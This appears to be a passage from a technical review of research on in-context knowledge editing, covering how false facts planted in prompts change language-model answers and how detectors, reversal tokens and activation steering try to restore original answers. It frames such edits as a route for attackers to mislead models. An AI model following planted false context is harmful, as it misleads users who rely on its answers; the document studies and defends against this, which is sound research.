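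The bare query "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" could continue with "French", but also with "a" or "the". After some thirty demonstrations in which a language usually follows immediately, a language is much more likely. The IKE prompt then narrows the choice further by stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before the query repeats the same words. The demonstrations and the repetition would concentrate the probability on one token even if the statement were true.

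A better test would include unedited prompts that share these features. Putting 870 tokens of unrelated text before the question would test the effect of length. Demonstrations about other people, with no statement about Darrieux, would test the effect of the format. The most informative control would be a complete IKE prompt whose "new fact" is that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, which would differ from an edit only in not conflicting with the model's memory. If the detector flagged this prompt as often as the English version, it would be detecting answers supplied by the prompt, whether or not they changed the model's answer.

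Youssef and colleagues report no such controls. Their scores show that a model's output after an IKE prompt differs from its output after a bare question, but not how much of the difference comes from the changed fact. This matters for any application that puts retrieved documents before a question, because its prompts will normally be long and contain the answer. The test also omits single-sentence edits, and Mao and colleagues found that detectors trained on one editing method generalise poorly to others.

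Even with better controls, this method could not identify which edits are malicious, because the ten probabilities contain no information about whether the new fact is true.

### Detecting first and reversing second

The published rates give a rough estimate of what detection would add to reversal. Suppose Llama 3.1 receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of which contain an edit. Adding continuous reversal tokens to every prompt would restore $100 \times 0.837 \approx 84$ original answers and alter $900 \times 0.085 \approx 77$ answers to unedited prompts.

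If it adds the tokens only when the detector flags a prompt, the numbers become

$$100 \times 0.861 \times 0.837 \approx 72 \text{ restored}, \qquad 900 \times 0.213 \times 0.085 \approx 16 \text{ altered}.$$

| Policy | Edited prompts restored | Unedited prompts altered | Outputs that match the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal tokens | 1 | 0 | 901 |
| Tokens on every prompt | 84 | 77 | 907 |
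| Tokens on flagged prompts | 72 | 16 | 956 |

Adding the tokens to every prompt has almost no net benefit, because the damage to ordinary answers cancels most of the gain. Adding them only when an edit is detected restores 12 fewer answers but avoids altering about 60. With detection, the tokens do more good than harm once about 2.5% of prompts are edited, compared with about 9% without it.

The calculation assumes that the detector and the tokens are independent, so that flagged prompts are as easy to reverse as any others and as exposed to side effects. This is probably not quite true, because the detector presumably flags prompts on which the model is confident. A confident answer to an unedited question may be harder for the token to change, in which case fewer than 16 would be altered. An edit the model is confident in may also be harder to reverse, in which case fewer than 72 would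 be restored. Neither possibility can be tested with the published averages.

The false-alarm rate is a bigger concern because it was measured on bare questions of about eight tokens. Unedited prompts in a real application may contain instructions and documents. If the detector responds to these as it does to edits, it could flag nearly all unedited prompts. The application would then alter 77 answers to restore 72, which is worse than having no detector.

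Even at the published rate, fewer than a third of the 278 flagged prompts would contain an edit. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher value of $P(\text{edited})$ before acting, but would then miss more edits. Youssef and colleagues report only one operating point for each model, so it is unknown how many more edits would be missed for a given reduction in false alarms.

### Access to the probabilities

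Youssef and colleagues assumed that users can obtain ten probabilities, citing commercial models such as GPT-3.5. Many newer models no longer offer them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for log probabilities (the logarithms of these numbers), according to the company's *Changelog*. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for them whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. Developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the probabilities presumably remain available when they do.

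Support for log probabilities was already inconsistent in the previous generation. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error.

Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how developers could request up to 20 alternatives for each token on its Vertex AI platform. J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but it ignores requests for log probabilities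 and always returns that field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

In reasoning models, the token after the question normally begins the model's reasoning, so its probabilities would reveal little about the answer, even if the interface returned them. Someone would have to retrain the detector on the first token of the final answer, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would work there.

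Anyone who runs the model can still read the whole distribution, including people who run an open-weight model such as Llama on their own hardware. But an operator who can separate the user's question from the text before it can test more directly whether that text changed the answer, by running the question alone and comparing the two answers. This requires a second run but no trained classifier.

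### Original answers that stay in the top ten

The ten most probable tokens after an edit often include the original answer. Youssef and colleagues took the first token that GPT-J produced for each unedited question and looked for it in the top ten after the edit. They found it in more than 60% of cases, which led them to try reversal.

A user who can see the list could not tell from it which entry is the original answer, since nothing marks "French" as what the model would have said without the edit. The reversal tokens must also change the distribution well below its top few entries, rather than only promote a runner-up. On GPT-J, continuous tokens restored 80.8% of original answers on average. Even if they restored every answer that had stayed in the top ten, about 20 of those 80.8 percentage points would have to come from answers that had dropped out of it, or roughly half of all the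 answers that had dropped out.

The 60% figure is less direct evidence of memory than it seems, because the IKE prompt can keep the original answer probable. In the Darrieux prompt, at least ten demonstrations end with French as the correct language of someone else, such as Montesquieu or the actor Jean Gabin. A model with no information about Darrieux might still rank French among the ten most likely continuations of that prompt. Asking about invented people after the same demonstrations would give a baseline for how often this happens.

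The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the reversal scores on CounterFact. The model might also output "French" if the token cancelled only the final statement and not the effect of the demonstrations. The MQuAKE test provides evidence against this as a full explanation, because its prompts had no such demonstrations and continuous tokens still restored 63.5% of Llama 3.1's outputs, although first-token scoring leaves some uncertainty.

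### Reading the layers of GPT2-XL

The output shows only the end of the computation. To follow a prediction as it forms, Youssef and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A transformer turns its last vector into probabilities by comparing it with one stored vector for each vocabulary item. The logit lens applies this final step to the vectors of earlier layers as well:

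$$P^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}\left(h^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector at the last token of the prompt after layer $l$, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and $W_U$ is the matrix of stored vectors. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. $P^{(l)}$ is the model's actual output at the last layer, and at earlier layers it approximates what the model would output if it stopped there.

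They ran GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, on 2,000 questions in three conditions: no edit, an IKE prompt, and an IKE prompt followed by a BOS token. At each layer, they recorded the average rank of the token the model eventually produced, where rank 1 is the most probable.

Without an edit, the average rank kept changing until the last layer. After an IKE prompt, it stopped changing at layer 29, so the answer was already settled for the last 19 layers. With the BOS token added, the ranks again changed until the end, much as they did without an edit.

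Copying would explain the early settling. The IKE prompt contains the words of the question followed by "English", and transformers have attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next. A model that can copy the answer relies less on its later layers. If so, a true statement in the same place would probably settle just as early, and early settling would indicate copying in general. The control needed for the detector, a full IKE prompt with French as the new fact, would also test this.

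The results for the early layers are harder to interpret. The eventual output had an average rank of 10,989 in these layers after an IKE prompt and 5,275 once the BOS token was added. Youssef and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that BOS helps the model filter out candidates that come from the IKE prompt. But the two ranks mostly belong to different tokens. For the Darrieux question, the eventual output is "English" after the IKE prompt and "French" after a successful reversal. The difference in rank could reflect how the early layers rank those two words rather than any filtering. Both ranks are also thousands of places from the top, and the logit lens is least reliable in early layers because the vectors are not yet in the form that the final step normally receives.

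The analysis also leaves out the original answer. It would be useful to know where "French" ranks at each layer before the model outputs "English". It might rank first in the middle layers and then drop because of the prompt, or it might never rank high. A reversal method would have to preserve the original answer in the first case and retrieve it in the second.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) also found the first pattern in a related setting, using Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned to withhold particular facts when the prompt instructed them to. The models forgot up to 95% of the targeted facts while keeping 80% of unrelated knowledge. Yet the correct answer appeared in the middle layers and persisted until the final layer, where the forgetting occurred. The authors therefore write that the models "pretend to forget".

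Those models had learned to suppress an answer through changes to their weights, whereas an IKE prompt supplies a competing answer without changing the weights, so the finding may not carry over. It does show that an answer can be absent from the output and still be easy to read inside the model. There is also some causal evidence that the last layer affects whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, switched off a handful of neurons in that layer and found slightly more copying from the prompt.

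### Attention on the question

Attention is the only route by which the editing text can affect the question's tokens. For each position $i$, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Total attention is fixed, so attention on the editing text leaves less for the question. Youssef and colleagues averaged the attention weights on the question over 100 examples in GPT2-XL. With an IKE prompt in front, the question received 15% of the attention it had when it stood alone. Adding a BOS token between the prompt and the question raised this to 38%.

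A question on its own is the entire input, so these percentages should be close to the question's actual share of all attention. If so, without BOS the rest of the prompt received nearly six times as much attention as the question, and with BOS it received 1.6 times as much. The question makes up less than 1% of the tokens, so even 15% is far more than its length would suggest.

These figures fit the idea that BOS makes the model disregard earlier text, but they don't show how much attention the editing text still receives. With BOS in place, 62% of the attention goes somewhere other than the question, and the published average does not separate attention to the editing text from attention to the BOS token. If most of that 62% goes to BOS, the edit has nearly lost its influence, but if most goes to the editing text, the model must be restoring the original answer while still drawing heavily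 on text that contradicts it.

Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, because a position can receive a large weight and still contribute a vector that makes no difference to the answer. In the best run with one discrete token, BOS restored about three quarters of GPT2-XL's answers. If attention explains the effect, the question should have received more attention when BOS restored the answer than when it failed. That comparison would have been easy to make, but Youssef and colleagues do not report it. Showing causation would in any case require changing the attention and observing the effect on the answer.

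### Why BOS may work in GPT models and not in Llama 3.1

Youssef and colleagues suspect that a difference in training causes BOS to fail on Llama 3.1. That difference may be in how developers keep documents separate, but the explanation that follows is a hypothesis that nobody has tested on edits.

Most training documents are shorter than the sequences a model trains on, so developers pack several into one sequence. In the GPT-2 vocabulary, which GPT-J also uses, one special token serves both as BOS and as the marker for the end of a document. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) keeps its set-up close to the standard GPT approach. It joins all documents into one long stream, places an end-of-text token after each and cuts the stream into pieces of equal length, regardless of document boundaries.

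A model trained this way often has to predict the opening of a document while it can still attend to the end of an unrelated one. Using the unrelated text makes the predictions worse, so training should teach the model to discount whatever comes before the marker. An IKE prompt followed by a BOS token and a question resembles such a sequence, with the BOS token as the boundary between two documents.

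Developers can also separate documents with an attention mask. *SkyLadder* (2025) contrasts the ordinary causal mask, which hides only later tokens, with an intra-document mask, which also hides the other documents in the sequence. The intra-document mask sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $i$ and $j$ belong to different documents, which makes the weight $a_{ij}$ exactly zero. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists such a mask among its changes from Llama 2. A Llama model trained with this mask could not attend to earlier documents, so it had no occasion to learn that a boundary token means "disregard what came before". When a user puts BOS after an IKE prompt, no mask hides the prompt, and the model may not have learned to ignore it.

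The Llama developers found that the mask had limited impact in standard pre-training but was important for training on very long sequences. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because unmasked models may learn to ignore neighbouring documents by themselves. Both kinds of model would then perform about equally well on ordinary text and differ only when someone puts a boundary token in an unusual place. For longer sequences, *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) also found that masking gave better results than a separator token with full attention, which suggests that unmasked models only partly learn to ignore neighbouring documents. Similarly, BOS never restored all the answers, even on the GPT models.

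Other differences could explain the result equally well. Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for the beginning and end of a text. Its inputs normally start with the beginning token, so a second one in the middle of a prompt may be unlike what it was trained on. Llama 3.1 is also several years newer than the GPT models and was trained on far more data.

Several existing models would help separate these explanations. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V3 packed documents together without masking between them. If masking is the cause, a boundary token should cancel edits on DeepSeek-V3, even though it is newer than Llama 3.1. Olmo 3, an open model with published training scripts, would allow a closer comparison. Its main training stages ran without a document mask, and only the later long-context stage confined attention to single documents. Testing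 the model before and after that stage would hold the vocabulary and nearly all the training data constant, although a short masked stage might not remove behavior the model had already learned.

The hypothesis applies only to tokens that already exist in the vocabulary. Masking would explain why training left Llama 3.1 with no ordinary token that has the effect of the continuous tokens.

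## Steering experiments that switch a model from the prompt back to memory

The attention measurements in GPT2-XL showed where the model attended after an edit, but not whether that attention produced the edited answer. Researchers test for causes by changing a model's internal vectors while it runs and checking whether its answer changes. Several groups have used this method to make models give their original answers while a contradicting passage stays in the prompt, which reverses the edit without adding a token.

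### Changing activations while a model runs

Activation patching copies some of a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes a prompt, from one run into another. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token position. She then runs it on a target prompt, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. If the model now gives the source prompt's answer, the copied activations carried information that determines the answer.

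Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ instead of copying one from another run. It usually acts on the residual stream, the running vector $h$ at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The model's weights stay the same.

A simpler intervention is to block attention to particular words. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this for the last token in GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" On prompts where the model answered from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" in the middle and late layers made "Paris" more probable. Blocking attention to the first "France" made "Paris" less probable, so the model was drawing some of its own knowledge from the subject's name in the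 false sentence. Attention to an editing text can therefore make the original answer more or less probable, which is another reason average attention weights are hard to interpret.

### Attention heads and their changing roles

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads in total. Jin and colleagues found that some heads in the later layers mainly promote the answer from the prompt, which they called context heads, and others mainly promote the answer from memory, which they called memory heads. Their method, PH3, finds the context heads and switches them off.

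To score a head, they run the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an "unknown" token replaces "Rome". They then rerun the original prompt, giving the tested head its output from the altered prompt and holding every other head at its original output. The score is the resulting change in the gap between the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris". Holding the other heads fixed prevents changes in their outputs from affecting the score.

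On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Switching off the same heads helped less with other relations. On GPT-J, the share rose from 41.5% to 63.3% for official languages and only from 54.0% to 58.9% for the countries of cities and other places. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, and they did not measure what else the model loses without them.

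A head's role can also depend on the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared two kinds of false context in Gemma 2B, a single contradicting sentence and a coherent paragraph that elaborates on the false claim. Switching off one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effect after a single sentence had the opposite effect after a paragraph.

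Heads also interfere with one another. With a coherent paragraph in the prompt, the original answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although switching off each of the ten on its own had helped.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small theoretical model, a transformer with two layers and one head in each. They show that it can learn to recall facts and to copy from the prompt, with the second head doing both. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model outputs the remembered fact if

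$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the strengths of the second head's attention to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths with which it then copies or recalls. The first head supplies the information that copying needs. Switching off the first head therefore turns the second into a pure recall head, and a method that also switches off the second, because it looked like a context head in the original run, removes the memory it was supposed to free.

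Li and colleagues' own method, JUICE ("Just Run Twice"), avoids this by running the model twice. The first run is undisturbed and saves the outputs of about five heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, so a change in one head cannot alter the correction for the next. Li and colleagues used four examples about capitals to choose heads that had a consistent effect across all types of context, then tested them on six relations, from athletes' sports to company founders. The table gives the average percentage of factually correct answers.

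| Model and false context | No intervention | PH3 | JUICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, one sentence | 11.3 | 41.1 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 2B, paragraph | 0.2 | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, one sentence | 25.9 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, paragraph | 0.2 | 54.5 | 83.0 |

Without any false context, Gemma 2B answers 78.1% of these questions correctly and Llama 2 answers 82.5%. On average, JUICE restored nearly all of Gemma's accuracy and all of Llama's, even after a paragraph that otherwise misled both models almost every time.

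These are strong results, but the questions are simple and the false paragraphs follow a template. *CUB* (2025), an independent benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, located PH3's heads on CounterFact and then tuned how many to switch off separately for each test dataset. An operator facing an unknown edit could not do this tuning. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found that results also depended on the test material when two facts conflicted inside the weights, rather than between prompt and weights. On OPT-2.7B, their best single-layer intervention switched the answer in 67% of synthetic conflicts but only 30% of real-world ones. They found no single circuit that handled such conflicts in general.

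### One number that selects the source

If a model selects between the prompt and its memory, some activation should encode which one it will use before the answer appears. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for that activation, rather than the heads that carry each answer, in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024).

The experiments began with pairs of prompts that differ only in one instruction, so any difference between the activations in the two runs must come from that instruction. For example, both prompts might state that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital of France, but one adds "Ignore the context" and the other "Only listen to the context". The right answers are Paris and London, respectively. The score, pair accuracy, counts a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly, so a model that always copies from the prompt scores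 zero.

Minder and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they first fine-tuned on 2,048 examples to follow the two instructions reliably. The contexts came from Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false facts.

To find the layers that matter, they patched the outputs of the attention layers at the last token from one version of a prompt into the other. Testing every combination of 32 layers would take billions of runs, so they searched in steps. They started patching at the first layer and added layers until the source prompt's answer became highly probable somewhere in the network. Then they dropped layers from the start of that range while the answer stayed probable. If later layers suppressed the answer, they patched those layers too.

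Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from the prompt's answer to the answer in its memory, or the reverse. The prompt's answer did not become probable inside the model until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to set which source the model will use, and later layers retrieve the answer from that source. Layer 24 was important for retrieving both kinds of answer.

Minder and colleagues then tested how little of the layer-16 vector had to change. They trained a vector $u$ of length one, with the model frozen, and used it to build a rank-1 projection $P = uu^\top$, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $u$. For a source prompt $s$ and a target prompt $t$, the patched vector is

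$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

This replaces the target vector's component along $u$ with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $u$ to maximize the probability of the source's answer. The two prompts differ only in their instruction, so if the model then gives the source's answer, a single number, $u^\top h$, is enough to carry the instruction's effect.

Once $u$ is known, the source prompt is no longer necessary. The value along $u$ can be set by hand:

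$$\tilde{h} = (I - P)\,h + c\,u, \qquad c = -6 \text{ for memory}, \quad c = +6 \text{ for the prompt}$$

In a two-dimensional example with $u = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, steering to memory replaces the first component, 3, with $-6$, which gives $(-6, 4)$. In Llama 3.1 the vector has 4,096 dimensions, and the intervention changes it along one direction, at one layer and one token. Minder and colleagues chose $\pm 6$ using a validation set.

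The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with the value set by hand and no written instruction, compared with 95% with the instruction. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so setting the value to $-6$ must have produced the original answer at least 83% of the time. The ordinary instruct model, which had never trained on this task, scored 73% with the same $u$, well above its score with written instructions. This result matters more for reversal because it means the fine-tuning did not create the direction.

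The base model, which has no training as an assistant, scored 0% when steered without examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering it gave better results than steering the fine-tuned model. The examples presumably supplied the answer format that the base model lacked, so the 0% score does not mean that it lacks the direction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), though each model family needed its own.

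### A direction from simple subtraction

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained a steering direction without training anything. They ran each question twice, once alone and once after a passage with a false answer, and averaged the residual-stream vectors at the last token over many questions. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{question alone}} - \bar{h}_{\text{passage and question}}$$

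Adding a positive multiple of $v$ moves an edited prompt's vector towards the model's state when it sees only the question. Each model was steered at the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, which was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 and layer 16 in Gemma 2.

The main test set, NQ-Swap, takes passages that answer a question and replaces the answer with something else. In one, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. They searched up to 256 tokens of output and counted a success only if the original answer appeared and the passage's answer did not. This criterion is stricter than the first-token matching used for reversal tokens.

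They compared their method with eight earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of original answers on NQ-Swap for four of these, including SpARE, which steers features extracted by a second, smaller network. The trained direction comes from the experiments with paired instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
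| Trained direction | 53.5 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 52.1 |
| PH3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 49.5 |
| JUICE | 53.4 | 53.3 | 78.4 | 57.1 |
| SpARE | 58.7 | 49.2 | 77.3 | 55.4 |
| Difference of means | 56.8 | 54.6 | 80.9 | 59.0 |

The difference of means did best on three of the four models, but never beat the runner-up by more than 2.5 points. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method, as steering added 48 points on Gemma and 8 on Qwen. The models knew all of the original answers, so complete reversal would recover close to 100% of them. On three of the four models, steering left more than 40% unrecovered.

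Some failures persisted at every steering strength tested. After a passage that put George V Coast in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" when asked which continent the coast belongs to, although it correctly answered "Antarctica" without the passage. In other cases, it gave both answers. After a passage crediting the singer Dido with "White Wedding", stronger steering made the model add that the song was by Billy Idol, but it never stopped naming Dido.

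Lou and colleagues also tested false evidence of four strengths on NQ-Swap, labelled 1, 2, 4 and 8. They do not define the unit, which may be the number of passages. Steered Llama 3.1 gave the original answer in 56.8% of cases at the lowest strength and 47.9% at the highest. Without steering, the rate fell from 33.7% to 17.1%. The gain from steering therefore grew from 23 to 31 points, which only partly offset the effect of the stronger evidence.

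Transfer to other datasets was uneven. Steering with the direction from NQ-Swap raised Llama's rate of original answers on Li and colleagues' false paragraphs from 15.8% to 83.9%. On CounterFact, the source of the facts in IKE prompts, Llama's rate rose only from 35.7% to 38.9%, while Gemma's rose from 48.0% to 76.8%.

In a separate analysis of steering strength, Llama scores higher on CounterFact, at 48.1%, but steering reduces the number of valid outputs from 2,160 to 1,565. If the percentages are shares of valid outputs, the model gave about 753 original answers with steering and about 780 without it. The apparent gain would then come entirely from excluding outputs that steering made invalid. Lou and colleagues do not explain what makes an output invalid, so this reading is uncertain, but the possibility makes the CounterFact results weak evidence for reversal on Llama.

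### Is the direction specific to conflict?

The difference of means compares prompts with a passage to prompts without one, so it could reflect the presence of any text before the question. Lou and colleagues checked this by computing two more directions, one from passages that supported the correct answer and one from irrelevant passages. On the false paragraphs, the direction from conflicting passages raised the rate of original answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, compared with 72.6% for the direction from supporting passages and 74.0% for the one from irrelevant passages.

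They correctly conclude that the direction captures more than general sensitivity to context, but by the same figures, steering achieved about 80% of the gain even when the passages used to find the direction contained no conflict. The three directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.87 and 0.90 (identical directions would score 1). In this case, steering probably works mostly by making the model behave as if nothing came before the question.

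This would be a serious side effect in an application that needs the model to read documents. Even on questions with no passage, steering towards memory changed 11% of correct answers on CounterFact and 19% on MacNoise, a second dataset of altered passages. The figure for continuous reversal tokens on Llama 3.1 was 8.5%, though on different questions.

The meaning of the direction is also less clear on longer tasks. Lou and colleagues used it to improve answers from retrieved documents and conversation histories, where the model should follow the supplied text. Their examples list positive values of $\alpha$, which by their definition push towards memory. Yet in one example, the steered model switched from Andy Murray, the real winner of Wimbledon in 2013, to Dominic Thiem, the name in the documents. They do not say whether they reversed the sign convention for these tasks or the same push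 has the opposite effect there.

### Whether models normally use these directions

The main objection to steering as an explanation is that an intervention can change an answer through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. A large enough intervention might override the computation that normally selects a source. This objection applies less to the trained direction, because Minder and colleagues found it by swapping values that occurred naturally. They also found a correlation of 0.908 between how well a model did the task and how far apart its values on this direction were under explicit instructions to follow or ignore the context. But the natural values all came from prompts with these instructions, which ordinary edited prompts lack.

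*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested natural use with prompts that contain no such instruction and vary only in how authoritative a false claim sounds. One prompt states that the grass is definitely purple, while another mentions an unverified rumour that it is. Qwen2.5-7B followed the authoritative version about 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

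They computed an authority direction $s$ from prompts in which the claim was true, so no conflict between prompt and memory could influence it. With ordinary steering along this direction, adding four times the average difference between authoritative and rumour prompts raised the rate at which Qwen believed the rumour from 14% to 76%, and subtracting three times the difference lowered belief in the authoritative claim from 90% to 6%.

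These pushes are several times larger than the natural difference, so Shih and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They took the value $z = s^\top h$ from the authoritative version of a prompt and put it in the rumour version, leaving the rest of the vector alone:

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

Here $H$ and $L$ stand for high and low authority. They made the reverse swap too, and repeated both at eight layers. Their measure adds up the two effects and compares the sum with the natural gap between the rates $p_H$ and $p_L$ at which the model follows the claim:

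$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

The swaps closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 and 30% in OLMo 2. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Since the swapped values all occur in normal runs, this is good evidence that something along these directions affects whether the models treat a claim as true.

However, the effects are smaller than these percentages suggest, because each percentage adds together two swaps, and complete success in both would give 200%. If a model followed authoritative claims 90% of the time and rumours 10% of the time, a gap closure of 68% would mean that each swap moved the rate by an average of 27 points across the 80-point gap. Most of the effect of authority must therefore depend on something other than the authority direction. The evidence is also weaker for Llama and OLMo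 than for Qwen, because some of their control directions, built to resemble the model's ordinary variation, came much closer to matching the authority direction's effect.

Shih and colleagues then asked Qwen what objects are made of instead of what colour they are. An authority direction learned from the material questions closed 57% of the gap on those questions, but the direction learned from colours closed only 9%, and the best control closed 4%. On the colour questions, the material direction closed 21% of the gap, compared with 74% for the colour direction.

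The values themselves carried over much better. Inserting values from colour prompts along the material direction closed 68% of the gap. Average values worked as well as values from individual prompts, which suggests that the swap transferred little more than a setting of "high" or "low". The model seems to represent authority in both tasks but to store it along different directions.

A representation can be easy to read in a new task and still have little effect there. When an authority direction found on questions about US states was applied to questions about countries, or the reverse, it distinguished authoritative from doubtful claims almost perfectly. But changing the model's activations along that direction at any single layer barely affected the answers. This test was weaker than the one on colours, which changed eight layers at once, so it may understate the direction's influence.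 In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between detection and steering when moving from factual questions to programming. A classifier trained on Llama 3 activations from factual questions could detect which source a programming answer relied on with up to 81% accuracy at the best layer, but steering improved on a random baseline by at most 12.6%.

The transfer results on NQ-Swap and on authority do not directly contradict each other. Lou and colleagues' direction reflects whether a passage is present, and they pushed along it by up to three times the average difference. A push of that size may work across datasets even if the model's normal choice depends on directions specific to each task. Such a push might be enough for someone who only wants the original answer back, but it would not explain how the model normally chooses, and there would be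 little reason to expect it to work on a new kind of prompt.

### Conditions that favour memory

Models also differ greatly in how readily they abandon their own answers, so a fixed steering intervention has to work from different baselines. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured this in 31 models with prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. Larger models tended to keep their original answers more often, partly because small models do not know many of the facts. In 17 of the 31 models, answers about frequently mentioned countries were clearly more resistant to the false statement than answers about rarely mentioned ones.

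Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. It raised the share of such answers by 21 percentage points in the instruct versions of Ministral 3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. A coherent paragraph supporting the false claim made the answer given in the prompt more probable in every model.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Changing it, for example from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points (the figure in the paper's abstract is 80).

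Text between the false statement and the question also affected the answers, but the effect varied with the model and the text. In Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some Ministral models, similar filler lowered this share by up to 39 percentage points. Statements about the capitals of other countries lowered it in nearly all Pythia models. This resembles the persuasion-token result on GPT-J, where a hundred later edits about other subjects nearly cancelled the first one.

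Adding a true sentence to the prompt can also preserve the original answer. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a correct statement followed by a false one, it chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time. It mostly copied that answer from the correct statement instead of recalling it, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model can recover an answer that the prompt does not contain.

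### Prospects for a general-purpose reversal

None of these steering experiments used a full IKE prompt. Their contradicting texts were much shorter:

| Dataset | Text that contradicts the original answer |
|---|---|
| World Capital | One sentence, or a rewritten version in document form |
| Li and colleagues' six relations | One sentence, or a paragraph of about 120 tokens |
| Fakepedia | A generated paragraph |
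| NQ-Swap and MacNoise | A passage with the answer replaced |
| CounterFact, as used for steering | A phrase that states the edited answer |
| Colour and material questions | One sentence |

A full IKE prompt supplies a false answer, and its demonstrations also set a pattern of following the prompt. Attention heads that change roles when the context grows from a sentence to a paragraph could easily change again when it includes thirty demonstrations. The steering results are therefore more relevant to edits that consist of the new fact alone, which are also the easiest for an attacker to write.

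The difference-of-means method would be simple to test on IKE because the 2,000 edited prompts from the reversal-token experiments already come with the same questions unedited, and the method requires no other data. The results on Llama 3.1 could then be compared with those for continuous tokens, which no published study appears to have done.

Even if a direction fitted to IKE prompts worked, it would probably not reverse every kind of in-context edit. The evidence from authority and from attention heads suggests that an intervention works best on the kind of prompt used to find it. An operator might keep several directions for different kinds of edit, but would then have to recognise which kind was present. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which a user who suspects a hidden edit normally lacks.

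Making the steering selective may be harder than making it strong. Setting the value along $u$ to $-6$ determines which source the model uses for its next answer, but not which sentence in the prompt it should ignore. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a newspaper article and then for criticisms of its argument. The criticisms need knowledge from outside the article, but the summary should come from the article itself, so a model restricted to memory would fail at it.

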